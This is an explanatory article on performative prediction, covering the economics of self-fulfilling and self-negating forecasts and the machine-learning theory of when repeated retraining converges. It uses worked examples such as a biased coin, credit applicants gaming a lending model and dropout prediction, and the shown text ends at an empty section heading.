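# Performative prediction: how widely used AI advice changes what it predicts

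## How a published prediction can change its own outcome

Performative prediction is prediction in which the forecast, once someone publishes it or acts on it, influences the outcome it describes. Forecasts about people often have this effect, though weather forecasts mostly do not. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the subject, gives one example of a prediction that helps bring about its outcome and one of a prediction that makes its outcome less likely. A video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A navigation service predicts light traffic on a route, so drivers switch to that route and traffic there gets heavier.

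The video prediction is self-fulfilling because people's response moves the outcome towards the forecast. The traffic prediction is self-negating because the response moves the outcome away from it. Both terms describe the direction of that movement, not the forecast's final accuracy. For example, a forecast of 80 per cent turnout that raises turnout from 40 to 60 per cent is self-fulfilling, although it is still 20 points too high.

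Medical predictions can be self-defeating or self-fulfilling. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that estimate how likely a patient is to return to hospital soon after discharge. A high score can trigger extra follow-up care, which may keep the patient out of hospital and so make the score look wrong. With a model that predicts death, a high score may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would make the helpful model look less accurate and the harmful one more accurate.

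### Can a public forecast be right?

In *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting", 1928), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economics and statistics could not deliver valid forecasts of the economy, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the result. Adjusting the forecast for this reaction doesn't solve the problem, because the public then reacts to the adjusted forecast, which needs adjusting in turn, without end. Morgenstern compared the situation to Sherlock Holmes pursuing a criminal while each tries to guess what the other will do.

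Morgenstern was thinking mainly of self-negating forecasts. Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) described the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, using a parable set in 1932. The Last National Bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms more depositors, and within two days the bank has failed. Merton observed that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit, whereas the rumour of insolvency made the bank insolvent. He was most troubled that whoever started the rumour could then point to the failed bank as proof of having been right, which he called a "reign of error". He mentioned the self-negating kind, which he named "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

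Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the outset, so it fits poorly when the belief was neither true nor false beforehand. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, instead requires that a different belief would have produced a different outcome. If a teacher expects a pupil to excel and the pupil does, the expectation mattered only if a lower one would have led to worse results. Biggs also reserves the term for cases in which at least some of the people involved mistake the cause and assume that the belief merely reflected the facts. The literature on performative prediction drops this last condition, so a forecast can count as self-fulfilling even when everybody understands its effect. It keeps the counterfactual condition, which is hard to check because we can observe only the outcome that followed the actual forecast.

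Two papers answered Morgenstern in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, which can draw voters to the predicted winner (the bandwagon effect) or to the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which the forecaster keeps secret, from a public one, which people can react to. Both papers showed that, under mild conditions, there is always at least one public prediction that comes true even though it changes events.

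Simon's argument can be shown on a graph. Let y be the outcome, such as a candidate's share of the vote, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let ŷ be the published forecast. The response function R gives the outcome that each forecast would cause, so y = R(ŷ). A forecast comes true if ŷ = R(ŷ). With the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, this happens wherever the curve of R meets the diagonal line y = ŷ.

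When the forecast is 0, the outcome R(0) is at least 0, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. When the forecast is 1, R(1) is at most 1, so the curve ends on or below it. Suppose also that R is continuous, which means that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. Then, by the intermediate value theorem, R(ŷ) − ŷ equals 0 at some forecast y*. The curve meets the diagonal there, and y* is called a fixed point of R. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also handles many variables at once and reduces to this argument when there is only one.

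The proof holds whether the response is self-fulfilling or self-negating. An underdog effect changes the value of y*, but y* still exists, so Morgenstern's regress does not show that a correct public forecast is impossible.

Critics objected to the continuity assumption. The cosmologist John Barrow argued in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things like choices. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports a similar doubt from Richard Henshel, who thought continuous reactions were so unlike real social behaviour that the theorem would rarely apply. The objection is correct for individuals, since a voter either turns out or does not, but it is much weaker for large groups. If a million voters each have their own threshold for turning out, turnout changes in steps of a millionth, and a forecast can be accurate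 to within an error too small to notice.

When many people react at the same threshold, there may be no single forecast that comes true. Suppose a candidate's supporters stay at home once victory looks safe, so the candidate gets 80 per cent of the vote if the forecast is below 50 per cent, and 20 per cent otherwise. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can still be right on average, however abruptly people's response changes, by choosing forecasts partly at random. In this example, the forecaster could toss a coin to choose between 49 and 51 per cent. The average forecast and the average result would both be 50 per cent, but each individual forecast would still miss by 31 points.

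Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved.

### Why the last outcome is a poor guide

Even where y* exists, the forecaster has to find it. An obvious way to try is to publish a forecast, observe the outcome, publish that outcome as the next forecast, and repeat. Each forecast is then the response to the previous one, ŷₜ₊₁ = R(ŷₜ), where t counts the rounds.

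If R(ŷ) = 0.3 + 0.5ŷ, the fixed point is 0.6, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. A first forecast of 0.4 produces an outcome of 0.5. Publishing 0.5 then produces 0.55, publishing 0.55 produces 0.575, and the gap to 0.6 halves each time. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes events whose true probability moves part of the way from its original value towards the value an expert announces. If the original probability is 0.6 and it moves half the distance, the result is the formula above.

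The response R(ŷ) = 1.2 − 1.5ŷ is self-negating, with its fixed point at 0.48, so a forecast of 0.48 would come true. If the first forecast is 0.5, only 0.02 away, the outcome is 0.45. Publishing 0.45 gives 0.525, and publishing 0.525 gives 0.4125. The forecasts swing from one side of 0.48 to the other, each 1.5 times as far from 0.48 as the one before. Outcomes have to stay between 0 and 1, so the response must be capped at those limits. The tenth forecast is therefore 0, the eleventh is 1, and the forecasts alternate between the two from then on.

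What separates the two cases is the slope of the response. Write the linear response as R(ŷ) = a + bŷ, where b, the feedback coefficient, is how far the outcome moves per unit of prediction. Subtracting the fixed point from both sides gives

ŷₜ₊₁ − y* = b(ŷₜ − y*).

Each round of republishing multiplies the difference between the forecast and the fixed point y* by b. The forecasts therefore converge to y* if b is strictly between −1 and 1. Otherwise, they converge only if the first forecast equals y*. They stay on one side of y* if b is positive and alternate sides if b is negative.

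| Slope b | Path of the forecasts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Steady approach | b = 0.5, y* = 0.6: 0.4, 0.5, 0.55 |
| Between −1 and 0 | Shrinking swings | b = −0.5, y* = 0.6: 0.4, 0.7, 0.55 |
| Above 1 | Steady escape | b = 2, y* = 0.5: 0.51, 0.52, 0.54 |
| Below −1 | Growing swings | b = −1.5, y* = 0.48: 0.5, 0.45, 0.525 |

In Merton's bank example, expectations move steadily away from a fixed point. Let ŷ be the share of depositors whom people expect to withdraw, and let R(ŷ) = 2ŷ − 0.5, capped at 0 and 1, be the share who then do. If people keep revising their expectation to match the result, an expectation of 0.51 climbs to 1 and everybody withdraws, while an expectation of 0.49 falls to 0 and nobody does. A difference of two percentage points at the start therefore decides whether the bank loses all its depositors or none. Forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 would each be correct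 if people believed them. Simon's argument guarantees that at least one correct forecast exists, but it doesn't identify the one depositors would prefer.

If the response is curved, the same test applies to the slope at the fixed point, but only for forecasts that start nearby. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (2025) uses this local test in a model of praise and backlash, where a slope above 1 produces runaway praise and a slope below −1 produces growing swings.

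Repeatedly updating and republishing a forecast can lead to a stable value in some conditions and an endless cycle in others. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* includes a "reversion" model, in which confident forecasts make the event less certain, as when supporters of a sure winner do not bother to vote. If p is the candidate's chance without any forecast, a forecast of ŷ changes the chance to 0.5w + (1 − w)p, with w = 4(ŷ − 0.5)². Suppose each new forecast is the chance that the last one produced. For a candidate with p = 0.9, the forecasts run 0.9, 0.644, 0.867, 0.685 and gradually settle at about 0.777. For a candidate with p = 1, a forecast of 1 cuts the chance to 0.5, a forecast of 0.5 restores it to 1, and the cycle never ends. The forecasts stop settling when p is above about 0.93.

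Proving that a true forecast exists is different from finding one by republishing, and people have confused the two from early on. The philosopher Roger Buck took the 1954 theorem to mean that correct public prediction is possible if the chain of adjusted forecasts converges. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) called this an "admittedly tempting mistake". A forecaster who knows R does not need the chain and can solve 1.2 − 1.5ŷ = ŷ, then publish the answer, 0.48, on the first day.

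Knowing R is the hard part. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the response in the 1954 price model depends on how much suppliers believe the forecast. Each degree of belief therefore has its own y*, and a forecaster who misjudges that belief will publish the wrong number. The paper also describes a 1964 extension by Rothschild to farm prices, where this year's planting depends on the prices growers expect. The price swings die away if forecasts are perfect and the market is stable, but the price never reaches equilibrium if forecasts are imperfect. Real responses are curved and shift as people learn how good the forecasts have been, so a forecaster can't work out R from two rounds of publishing, as they could if it were a fixed straight line.

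### What machine learning adds

A machine-learning model is a rule with adjustable numbers, called parameters and usually written θ. It predicts an outcome from facts about a case, called features. For example, it might use a borrower's income and past debts to predict the probability of default. A loss, such as the squared error (y − ŷ)², measures how wrong a prediction was, where y is the actual outcome and ŷ is the prediction. Training means searching for the parameters that minimize the average loss on the training data, which are past cases with known outcomes. Deployment means using the model on new cases. Retraining means fitting it again on newer data and deploying the result.

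The standard theory assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, whatever the model predicts about them. A bank's lending model can break that assumption. The model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and, as Fybish and Susnjak note, the extra burden can cause the default. To the bank's engineers this looks like distribution shift, which means that the data no longer resemble the training data, and the usual remedy is to retrain the model. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues founded the field of performative prediction with a theory in which the data depend on the deployed model. They called the rule that relates the two the distribution map. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces.

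A forecast can be correct and still have high performative risk, which is the expected error after people respond to the forecast. If borrowers repay with exactly the probability that the bank announces, so that R(ŷ) = ŷ, every forecast is correct. When the bank announces 0.5, half of them repay, but it can't predict which ones, and the expected squared error is 0.25. When it announces 1, they all repay and the error is zero. Perdomo proves more generally that a predictor can match outcomes under every test in a very broad class and still have the highest performative risk available.

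Morgenstern was concerned with a single public forecast about a whole economy. A modern platform makes a separate prediction for each person, who may never see it. A viewer sees only the video at the top of a page, and a borrower sees only an interest rate. These predictions have an effect when a system acts on them, whether or not anyone believes them, and the people affected have little reason to suspect that a forecast played a part. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that the response to a prediction can change the features used for prediction as well as the outcome, whereas the older economic models allowed only the outcome to change.

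The feedback coefficient, b, depends on how many people receive the advice. Suppose b would be −3 if everyone received it, and that the effect is proportional to the share of people who do. If a fifth of the population receives the advice, b is −0.6, and the predictions settle when the service keeps republishing the latest outcome. If half the population receives it, b is −1.5, the value in the example where the predictions swung out of control. Republishing the latest outcome stops working at around a third of the population, even though only the number of users has changed.

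Retraining makes that habit routine. A human forecaster who understood the regress could stop and solve for y*, but an ordinary retraining pipeline regularly fits a new model to whatever followed the last one, much as in the sequences above. The data it collects are also incomplete. A lender learns whether approved applicants repay but not whether rejected applicants would have, so the next training set doesn't show which refusals were mistakes. If the process settles, the data agree with the model because the model helped produce them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this state to an echo chamber because no incoming data count against the model, even if deploying a different one would have led to smaller errors.

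## Retraining when the model's influence is weak

Whether retraining settles depends mostly on how strongly changes to the model affect the data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) proved that retraining with a well-behaved loss settles whenever this effect is weak enough, and gave a formula for the threshold.

In their theory z stands for one case, meaning a person's features x together with the outcome y. Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of the model with parameters θ on cases from the distribution D. The distribution map assigns each model θ a distribution D(θ). It has no memory, so deploying the same model in January and in June produces the same data. In this notation, a model's performative risk is

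PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The model appears twice in the formula because it makes the predictions and also changes the people they are about. Repeated retraining ignores the second effect and fits the next model to the data that the current one, θₜ, produced:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin_θ Risk(θ, D(θₜ)),

where argmin_θ means the value of θ that makes the expression after it as small as possible. A model θ_S is performatively stable if this step returns the model it started from, and a model θ_O is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

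θ_S = argmin_θ Risk(θ, D(θ_S)),

θ_O = argmin_θ Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A bank can check whether its model is stable by refitting it on current data and seeing whether the parameters change. Refitting won't reveal whether the model is optimal because, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, current data generally don't show how well another model would do once it was in use.

### A coin that responds to the forecast

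Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each toss has a feature x, either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx. Here μ is the part of the bias that doesn't depend on the model, and ε is the strength of the feedback. Suppose both are 0.2, and consider only tosses with x = +1, since the other case is symmetric.

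Before anyone deploys a model, the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, so an engineer who ignores feedback fits θ = 0.2 and predicts 0.7. Deploying that model raises the true rate to 0.74. Retraining on the new data gives θ = 0.24, which raises the rate to 0.748, and the next round gives θ = 0.248. The sequence approaches θ = 0.25, where the model's prediction of 0.75 matches the true rate.

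With squared error as the loss, the performative risk is 0.25 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², or 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ² with these numbers. It is lowest at θ = 0.333.

| Model | θ | Predicted rate of heads | True rate of heads | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

The stable model is calibrated, which means that events it gives a 75 per cent chance happen 75 per cent of the time. The optimal model predicts 0.83 when the true rate is 0.77, but it has the lowest loss because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable. If the engineer deployed the optimal model, θ = 0.333, retraining would move away from it, first to 0.267 and then to 0.253, back towards the stable model.

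### When retraining is sure to settle

The convergence theorem makes one assumption about people and two about the loss.

The assumption about people is that the data don't change too sharply when the model's parameters change. Perdomo and colleagues measure the gap between two datasets by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that cases would have to move to turn one dataset into the other. The distribution map has sensitivity ε if changing the parameters by some amount never moves the data by more than ε times that amount.

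The loss has to be smooth, meaning that its slope with respect to the parameters changes by at most β for each unit that the case or the parameters change. A small change in a case then has only a small effect on which way the parameters should move. The loss also has to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere, with curvature of at least γ. This rules out a loss that has a flat bottom or slopes in a straight line.

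The feedback ratio is ρ = εβ/γ. By the theorem, if ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ.

The proof compares two models, θ and φ, that are a distance r apart.

1. Their data differ by at most εr, because of the limit on sensitivity.
2. Let G(φ) be the best fit to φ's data. The slope of the average loss on those data is zero at G(φ), because it is the bottom of the bowl.
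3. On θ's data, the slope at the same point can be at most βεr, because the data have moved by at most εr and the loss is smooth.
4. In a bowl with curvature γ, a point where the slope is at most βεr lies within βεr/γ of the bottom. The best fits to the two datasets are therefore at most ρr apart.

The curvature brings successive models closer together, while the shift in the data moves them apart. If ρ is below 1, the curvature has the larger effect in every round. Setting φ to the stable model, which retraining doesn't change, gives the theorem.

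For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so ρ equals ε, which is 0.2. The distance to the stable model does shrink by that factor with each retraining, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. For the linear response R(ŷ) = a + bŷ with squared error, ρ is the absolute value of b, so for the same ρ below 1, the models can either approach the stable model from one side or swing back and forth around it.

The speed of convergence matters as much as the guarantee that it will happen. If ρ is 0.2, three rounds of retraining remove 99 per cent of the initial distance. If ρ is 0.9, the same progress can take 44 rounds. A navigation service might complete 44 rounds in weeks, but a lender that has to wait a year each round to see who defaults would need 44 years.

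### How retraining fails

Perdomo and colleagues also show that each assumption is necessary by removing one at a time and finding a case where retraining never settles.

If the loss has no curvature, even very weak feedback can prevent retraining from converging. Suppose the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is y = εθ. The loss is a straight line in θ, so unless y is 0, the best fit is at one end of the range. If the current θ is slightly positive, y is positive and the best fit is −1. That makes y negative, so the next best fit is 1, and retraining alternates between the two forever. The model θ = 0 is stable, but retraining reaches it only if it starts there.

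A standard remedy is to add a penalty on large parameters, λθ²/2, which gives the loss a curvature of λ. Each retraining then multiplies θ by −βε/λ, so θ settles at 0 if λ is greater than βε. However, a penalised model usually fits its data less closely.

Without smoothness, retraining can alternate between two models even if the loss has plenty of curvature. The counterexample uses a loss with a sharp corner, C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², again with y = εθ. If C is large enough, retraining moves the model to the corner, however far away it is. With ε = 0.1, a model that starts at 2 moves to −5, then back to 2, and the cycle repeats.

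If ρ is 1 or more, retraining can diverge even when the loss satisfies both conditions. With squared error and y = 1 + εθ, retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. When ε is 1, each retraining raises θ by 1, so there is no stable model.

Retraining fails most abruptly when the outcome changes at a threshold. Suppose the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least ½, and 1 if it predicts less. Retraining then gives predictions of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever, each as wrong as it can be. No stable model exists because the response jumps, which is also why no correct forecast existed in the example of supporters who stay at home once victory looks safe. A model that always predicted ½ would be the performative optimum, with a squared error of 0.25 in every round instead of 1, but an engineer looking only at the latest data would always want to replace it.

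The conditions for a stable model to exist are much weaker than the conditions for retraining to converge to one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists for any finite sensitivity if the parameters are confined to a bounded range and the loss is continuous and convex, even if part of it is flat. This is the machine-learning counterpart of the 1954 result on public forecasts, and neither result shows how to reach the stable point.

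The curvature condition also excludes neural networks, whose loss is generally not convex in their parameters. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) instead assume that the data respond to the model's predictions and not to its parameters. This is more realistic, since a borrower sees a decision but not the parameters behind it. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction even when it isn't convex in the parameters. They prove that this is enough for retraining to converge, at least to a small neighbourhood of a stable model, if the data respond weakly.

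In exchange, Mofakhami and colleagues need a stricter measure of how far the data have moved. Under it, a new model can change how common existing kinds of case are, but it can't create new kinds. Their example is a system in which rejected applicants try again with features drawn at random from the original population. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of applicant, and the model rejects 60 per cent of one kind and 20 per cent of the other. The rejected applicants, 40 per cent of the total, draw again and split evenly between the two kinds, so the shares change from 50–50 to 40–60. When they retrained neural networks on data that shifted in this way, the networks reached stable predictions.

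### How far the stable model is from the best one

If retraining settles, it reaches the stable model, which may not be the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between the two is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the maximum change in the loss per unit change in a case.

Suppose the optimal model is a distance r from the stable one. On the stable model's data, moving that far from the best fit raises the average loss by at least γr²/2. The move also changes the data, and a shift to easier cases can lower the loss by at most Lεr. The optimal model's loss on its own data can't be higher than the stable model's, so the decrease must be at least as large as the increase, which means r can't be more than 2Lε/γ. This bound is small if the feedback is weak or the curvature is strong, and it applies whether or not ρ is below 1. For the coin, with θ between 0 and 1, L is 2 and the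 bound is 0.4, while the actual distance is 0.083.

The stable model is sometimes also the optimal one. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) describes a service that predicts how long a car journey will take. Suppose the trip takes 30 minutes in dry weather and rain would add 12, but each forecast minute above 30 deters enough drivers to save half a minute. A rainy-day forecast of 38 minutes then comes true exactly, because 42 − 0.5 × 8 = 38. No model can beat an error of zero, so the stable model is also optimal. In the coin example, the tosses stay random even when the forecast is calibrated, so a model can reduce its error further by making them less random.

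Searching for the optimal model directly is harder than retraining, even when feedback is weak. In the coin example with μ = 0.1, ε = 0.6 and θ limited to between 0 and 0.3, retraining still converges, to 0.25, because ρ is 0.6. But the performative risk is 0.25 − 0.2θ − 0.2θ², which curves downwards and is lowest at θ = 0.3. A curve of this shape can have a low point at each end of the range, so a search that always moves downhill may stop at the higher one.

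### Applicants who game a lending model

The main application in the 2020 paper is strategic classification, in which people change their features to get a better decision from a model. A loan applicant might open or close credit lines because the bank's score depends on them. Each applicant chooses new features x′ to maximise the benefit u(x′, θ) minus the cost c(x′, x) of changing from the original features x. The bank moves first and the applicants respond, which makes this a Stackelberg game. The bank's best move, which anticipates the response, is the performatively optimal model. Retraining does not anticipate the response, and before this paper there was no general guarantee that it would work when people game the model.

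Perdomo and colleagues tested it in a simulation based on 18,357 credit records from a public dataset, about 45 per cent of them from people who had defaulted. The bank predicts default from 10 features using logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities. Applicants can manipulate three of the features: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open, and how many property loans they have. The benefit to an applicant is a lower score for default risk, and the cost rises with the square of the change, divided by 2ε. The best response is then

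x′ = x − εθ

for each feature that applicants can change. If the bank gives a feature a weight of 0.5 and ε is 0.1, everybody lowers that feature by 0.05. The change doesn't affect whether they repay.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was large. In a version of the experiment with only two features, the models ended close to the performative optimum when feedback was weak and went back and forth without settling when it was strong.

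In the main simulation, the curvature comes from a penalty with γ = 1000/18,357, or about 0.054, and β is at least 2, so the theorem's guarantee requires ε to be below 0.027. Of the values that the researchers tried, only 0.01 met this condition. Yet in later experiments with the same simulator, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found the stable model by retraining until it converged at ε = 100, thousands of times the limit. The guarantee has to hold for the worst response that the assumptions allow, and the simulated applicants' responses were far from the worst.

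The response in the simulation is also unusually easy to handle. The formula changes every applicant's score by the same amount, whether or not they go on to default, so a bank can compensate by moving its cut-off. Real applicants differ in how much they know about the model and how easily they can change their finances, so their responses would change the ranking of scores as well as the average.

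Nobody knows how large ε is for a real bank. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* and knew of no study that had built a distribution map by deploying a series of real models and recording the data that followed each one. Such a study would be expensive, could be unethical, and would cover only the models it tried. Researchers have instead assumed a rule for how the data change in response to a model, as in the credit simulation, and tested retraining under that rule.

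### Small updates and rare releases

Exact retraining replaces the model with the best fit to the latest data. Many systems instead use gradient descent, which measures the slope of the average loss on current data and moves the parameters a short way downhill. If each update to the coin model covers half the distance to the latest best fit, θ moves from 0.2 to 0.22, 0.232 and then 0.239. It still converges to 0.25, but the remaining distance shrinks by a factor of 0.6 with each update, compared with 0.2 under exact retraining.

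Perdomo and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges if ε is below γ/(β + γ). When β and γ are equal, this is half the limit for exact retraining, γ/β. They did not know whether gradient descent needed the stricter limit. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that the difference came from the method of proof, and that the limit for gradient descent is also γ/β. At or above that limit, gradient descent can fail whatever the step size.

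Small steps work because the error in the slope is never large enough to reverse it. Ideally, the engineer would measure the slope on the data that the stable model produces, but only the current model's data are available. At a distance r from the stable model, the ideal slope is at least γr, and using the current model's data instead changes it by at most εβr. If ρ is below 1, the error is smaller than the slope, so the step still leads broadly towards the stable model. The error also shrinks as the model gets closer.

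In practice, engineers have only a sample of cases, not the whole distribution. The original guarantee for exact retraining on samples requires ρ to be below ½ and a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of features. With 10 features and one outcome, halving the permitted error would multiply the required sample by 2¹¹, or 2,048. Gradient descent avoids this exponential growth. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that it converges even if the engineer sees a single case before each update, provided that the steps get smaller over time. After k updates, the average squared distance to the stable model falls in proportion to 1/k, the same rate as without feedback. However, feedback replaces γ with γ − εβ in the formula, which acts like a loss of curvature and makes progress very slow as ρ approaches 1.

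Releasing a model changes the data but updating it in private does not, so the engineer has a choice that does not arise in ordinary machine learning. The engineer can release every update, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call greedy deployment, or make many private updates between releases, which they call lazy deployment. Greedy deployment needs fewer cases but more releases. Suppose that under lazy deployment, the number of cases collected between releases grows with the square of the number of releases so far. To bring the squared distance down to 0.0001, greedy deployment needs on the order of 10,000 cases and 10,000 releases, while lazy deployment needs about 100 releases but roughly a million cases. These figures leave out constant factors, which differ between the two methods.

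Whether greedy or lazy deployment works better depends on the strength of the feedback. In one experiment, the model estimates an average, and releasing the estimate θ shifts the true average to 10 + εθ, so the stable estimate is 10/(1 − ε). Greedy deployment reached it faster when ε was small. Lazy deployment did better when feedback was strong, because each release moved the data a long way and it helped to learn the new distribution well before the next release. Results in the credit simulator were similar, with greedy deployment ahead at ε = 0.001 and lazy deployment far ahead at ε = 100. Lazy deployment also means that users don't have to adapt to a new model every day.

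### Populations that react slowly

So far we have assumed that the data respond to each new model immediately. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may adjust to a navigation system within hours, while loan applicants may need years to learn how a new scoring model works. If the lender retrains in the meantime, the data reflect both old and new models.

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) allows for this by replacing the distribution map with a transition map. The next distribution, d′ = Tr(d; θ), depends on both the current distribution d and the deployed model θ. In one version, each round replaces a fixed fraction of the old data with data from the new response. If that fraction is half, exact retraining on the coin gives 0.2, 0.22, 0.232, 0.239, the same values that half-sized updates gave when the population reacted at once. In this version,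 a population that reacts slowly has the same effect as a learner that updates slowly, and the stable model is still 0.25.

Memory can also make feedback stronger. Brown and colleagues give an example with squared error in which the next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the last outcome. Retraining sets θ equal to d, so the last outcome affects the next one twice, through the model and through the population's memory. Each round multiplies the gap between successive models by 2ε. With ε = 0.6, the gap grows by a fifth each round, even though ε is below the old limit of 1.

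The general condition for convergence is ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε now limits the response both to the model and to the previous data. This is the earlier condition, ρ < 1, applied to the population's eventual response. If a lender keeps one model in place until the data stop moving, the total response can be as large as ε/(1 − ε) per unit change in the model. Replacing ε with that value in ρ < 1 gives the stricter condition. In the example with ε = 0.6, the eventual sensitivity is 1.5, so waiting for people to catch up before retraining would not help either.

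Waiting between retrainings saves work when the loop is stable. Brown and colleagues adapted the credit simulation to three groups of applicants, one responding to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. They compared retraining every round with retraining every third round, once all the groups had caught up. At ε = 1 and ε = 25, waiting reduced the number of retrainings needed, but retraining every round took less time overall in every setting they tried. At both values, accuracy reached a high level long before the parameters stopped changing, so a lender who tracked only accuracy might not notice that the model was still changing.

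The delay disadvantaged applicants who were slow to learn. At ε = 25, over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received 2.37 per cent more favourable predictions than the slowest group if the bank retrained every round, and 2.09 per cent more if it waited. The difference disappeared as the loop settled, so a bank that looked only at the stable state would miss it, although the applicants it refused in the early rounds would still have gone without those loans.

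### A world that also changes for other reasons

A recession can raise defaults whatever model a bank uses. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine such outside changes with feedback by treating the data in round t as a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ.

Pₜ is the distribution of the data that the model doesn't affect, and αₜ is the share of all the data that comes from it. The stable model that retraining is meant to reach can now be different in every round.

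The outside part of the data makes feedback less dangerous because it doesn't react to the model. Retraining keeps closing in on the current stable model if (1 − α)ρ is below 1, where α is the smallest share of the data that the outside part ever makes up. If at least half the data never respond to the model, ρ can be any value below 2. The predictions may still be poor, because the stable model may move faster than retraining can follow.

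Suppose that half the tosses in the coin example come from a second coin that is unaffected by the forecast. If the second coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the stable θ is 0.222. If its rate then rises to 90 per cent and stays there, the stable θ becomes 0.333, and retraining reaches 0.322 in one round and 0.332 in two. But if the rate switches between 70 and 90 per cent every round, each new model fits the round that has just ended and is deployed after the rate has changed. The engineer deploys about 0.232 when the stable value is 0.333, and 0.323 when it is 0.222. Leaving θ at 0.278 and never retraining would roughly halve the distance to the stable value.

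Lee and Zrnic measure this lag by summing, over all rounds, how much the deployed model's performative risk exceeds that of the round's stable model. They prove that for exact retraining, this total is at most proportional to the initial distance between the deployed and stable models plus the total distance the stable model travels. The total error therefore stays limited if the world drifts and then stops, but grows every round if the world keeps jumping. Their guarantee for updating on one case at a time is weaker, and they don't know whether the method is worse or the proof is too loose.

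One test of the theory used credit-card records from 30,000 people, with some applicants gaming the model and others ignoring it. When the features of those who ignored it changed at random every round, retraining did best if their share of the data shrank quickly. When those features stayed fixed, the order reversed, and retraining did best if everyone ignored the model.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, treat both slow responses and outside drift as special cases of data that can depend on every model deployed so far. There may then be no single model for retraining to settle on, so they define stability for a sequence of models. A sequence is stable if no fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that the sequence produced. The engineer's retrained models for the alternating coin are not stable in this sense, because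 the fixed model θ = 0.278 would have fitted the same tosses better.

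## Retraining when the model's influence is strong

Retraining is sure to settle only if ρ is below 1, which requires the data to change gradually as the model changes. Decisions based on a cutoff can break this condition. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated a system that predicts which pupils are at risk of dropping out. Schools often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites the Wisconsin data as evidence that the real chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

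Suppose pupils with predictions below 70 per cent get help that raises their chance by 10 points. Lowering a pupil's prediction from 70.1 to 69.9 per cent then changes that pupil's chance by 10 points, which is 50 times the change in the prediction. Lowering it from 70.01 to 69.99 gives a ratio of 500, and the ratio keeps growing as the change shrinks, so the pupil's sensitivity has no finite bound. The response of a whole state can be smoother, because a small change in the model moves only a few pupils across the cutoff if their scores vary widely. The response is steep if many scores lie close to the cutoff, and it jumps if many pupils share the same score.

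Influence can also be too strong without any jump. Hardt (2026) argues in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that in real settings the model is one of the main causes of the outcome, whereas the older theory treats its effect as a small error. Search engines are an example. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a randomised experiment, run through a browser extension, on how a search result's position affects clicks. They use the effect as a lower bound on the search engine's influence.

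### Why a stable model can be hard to find

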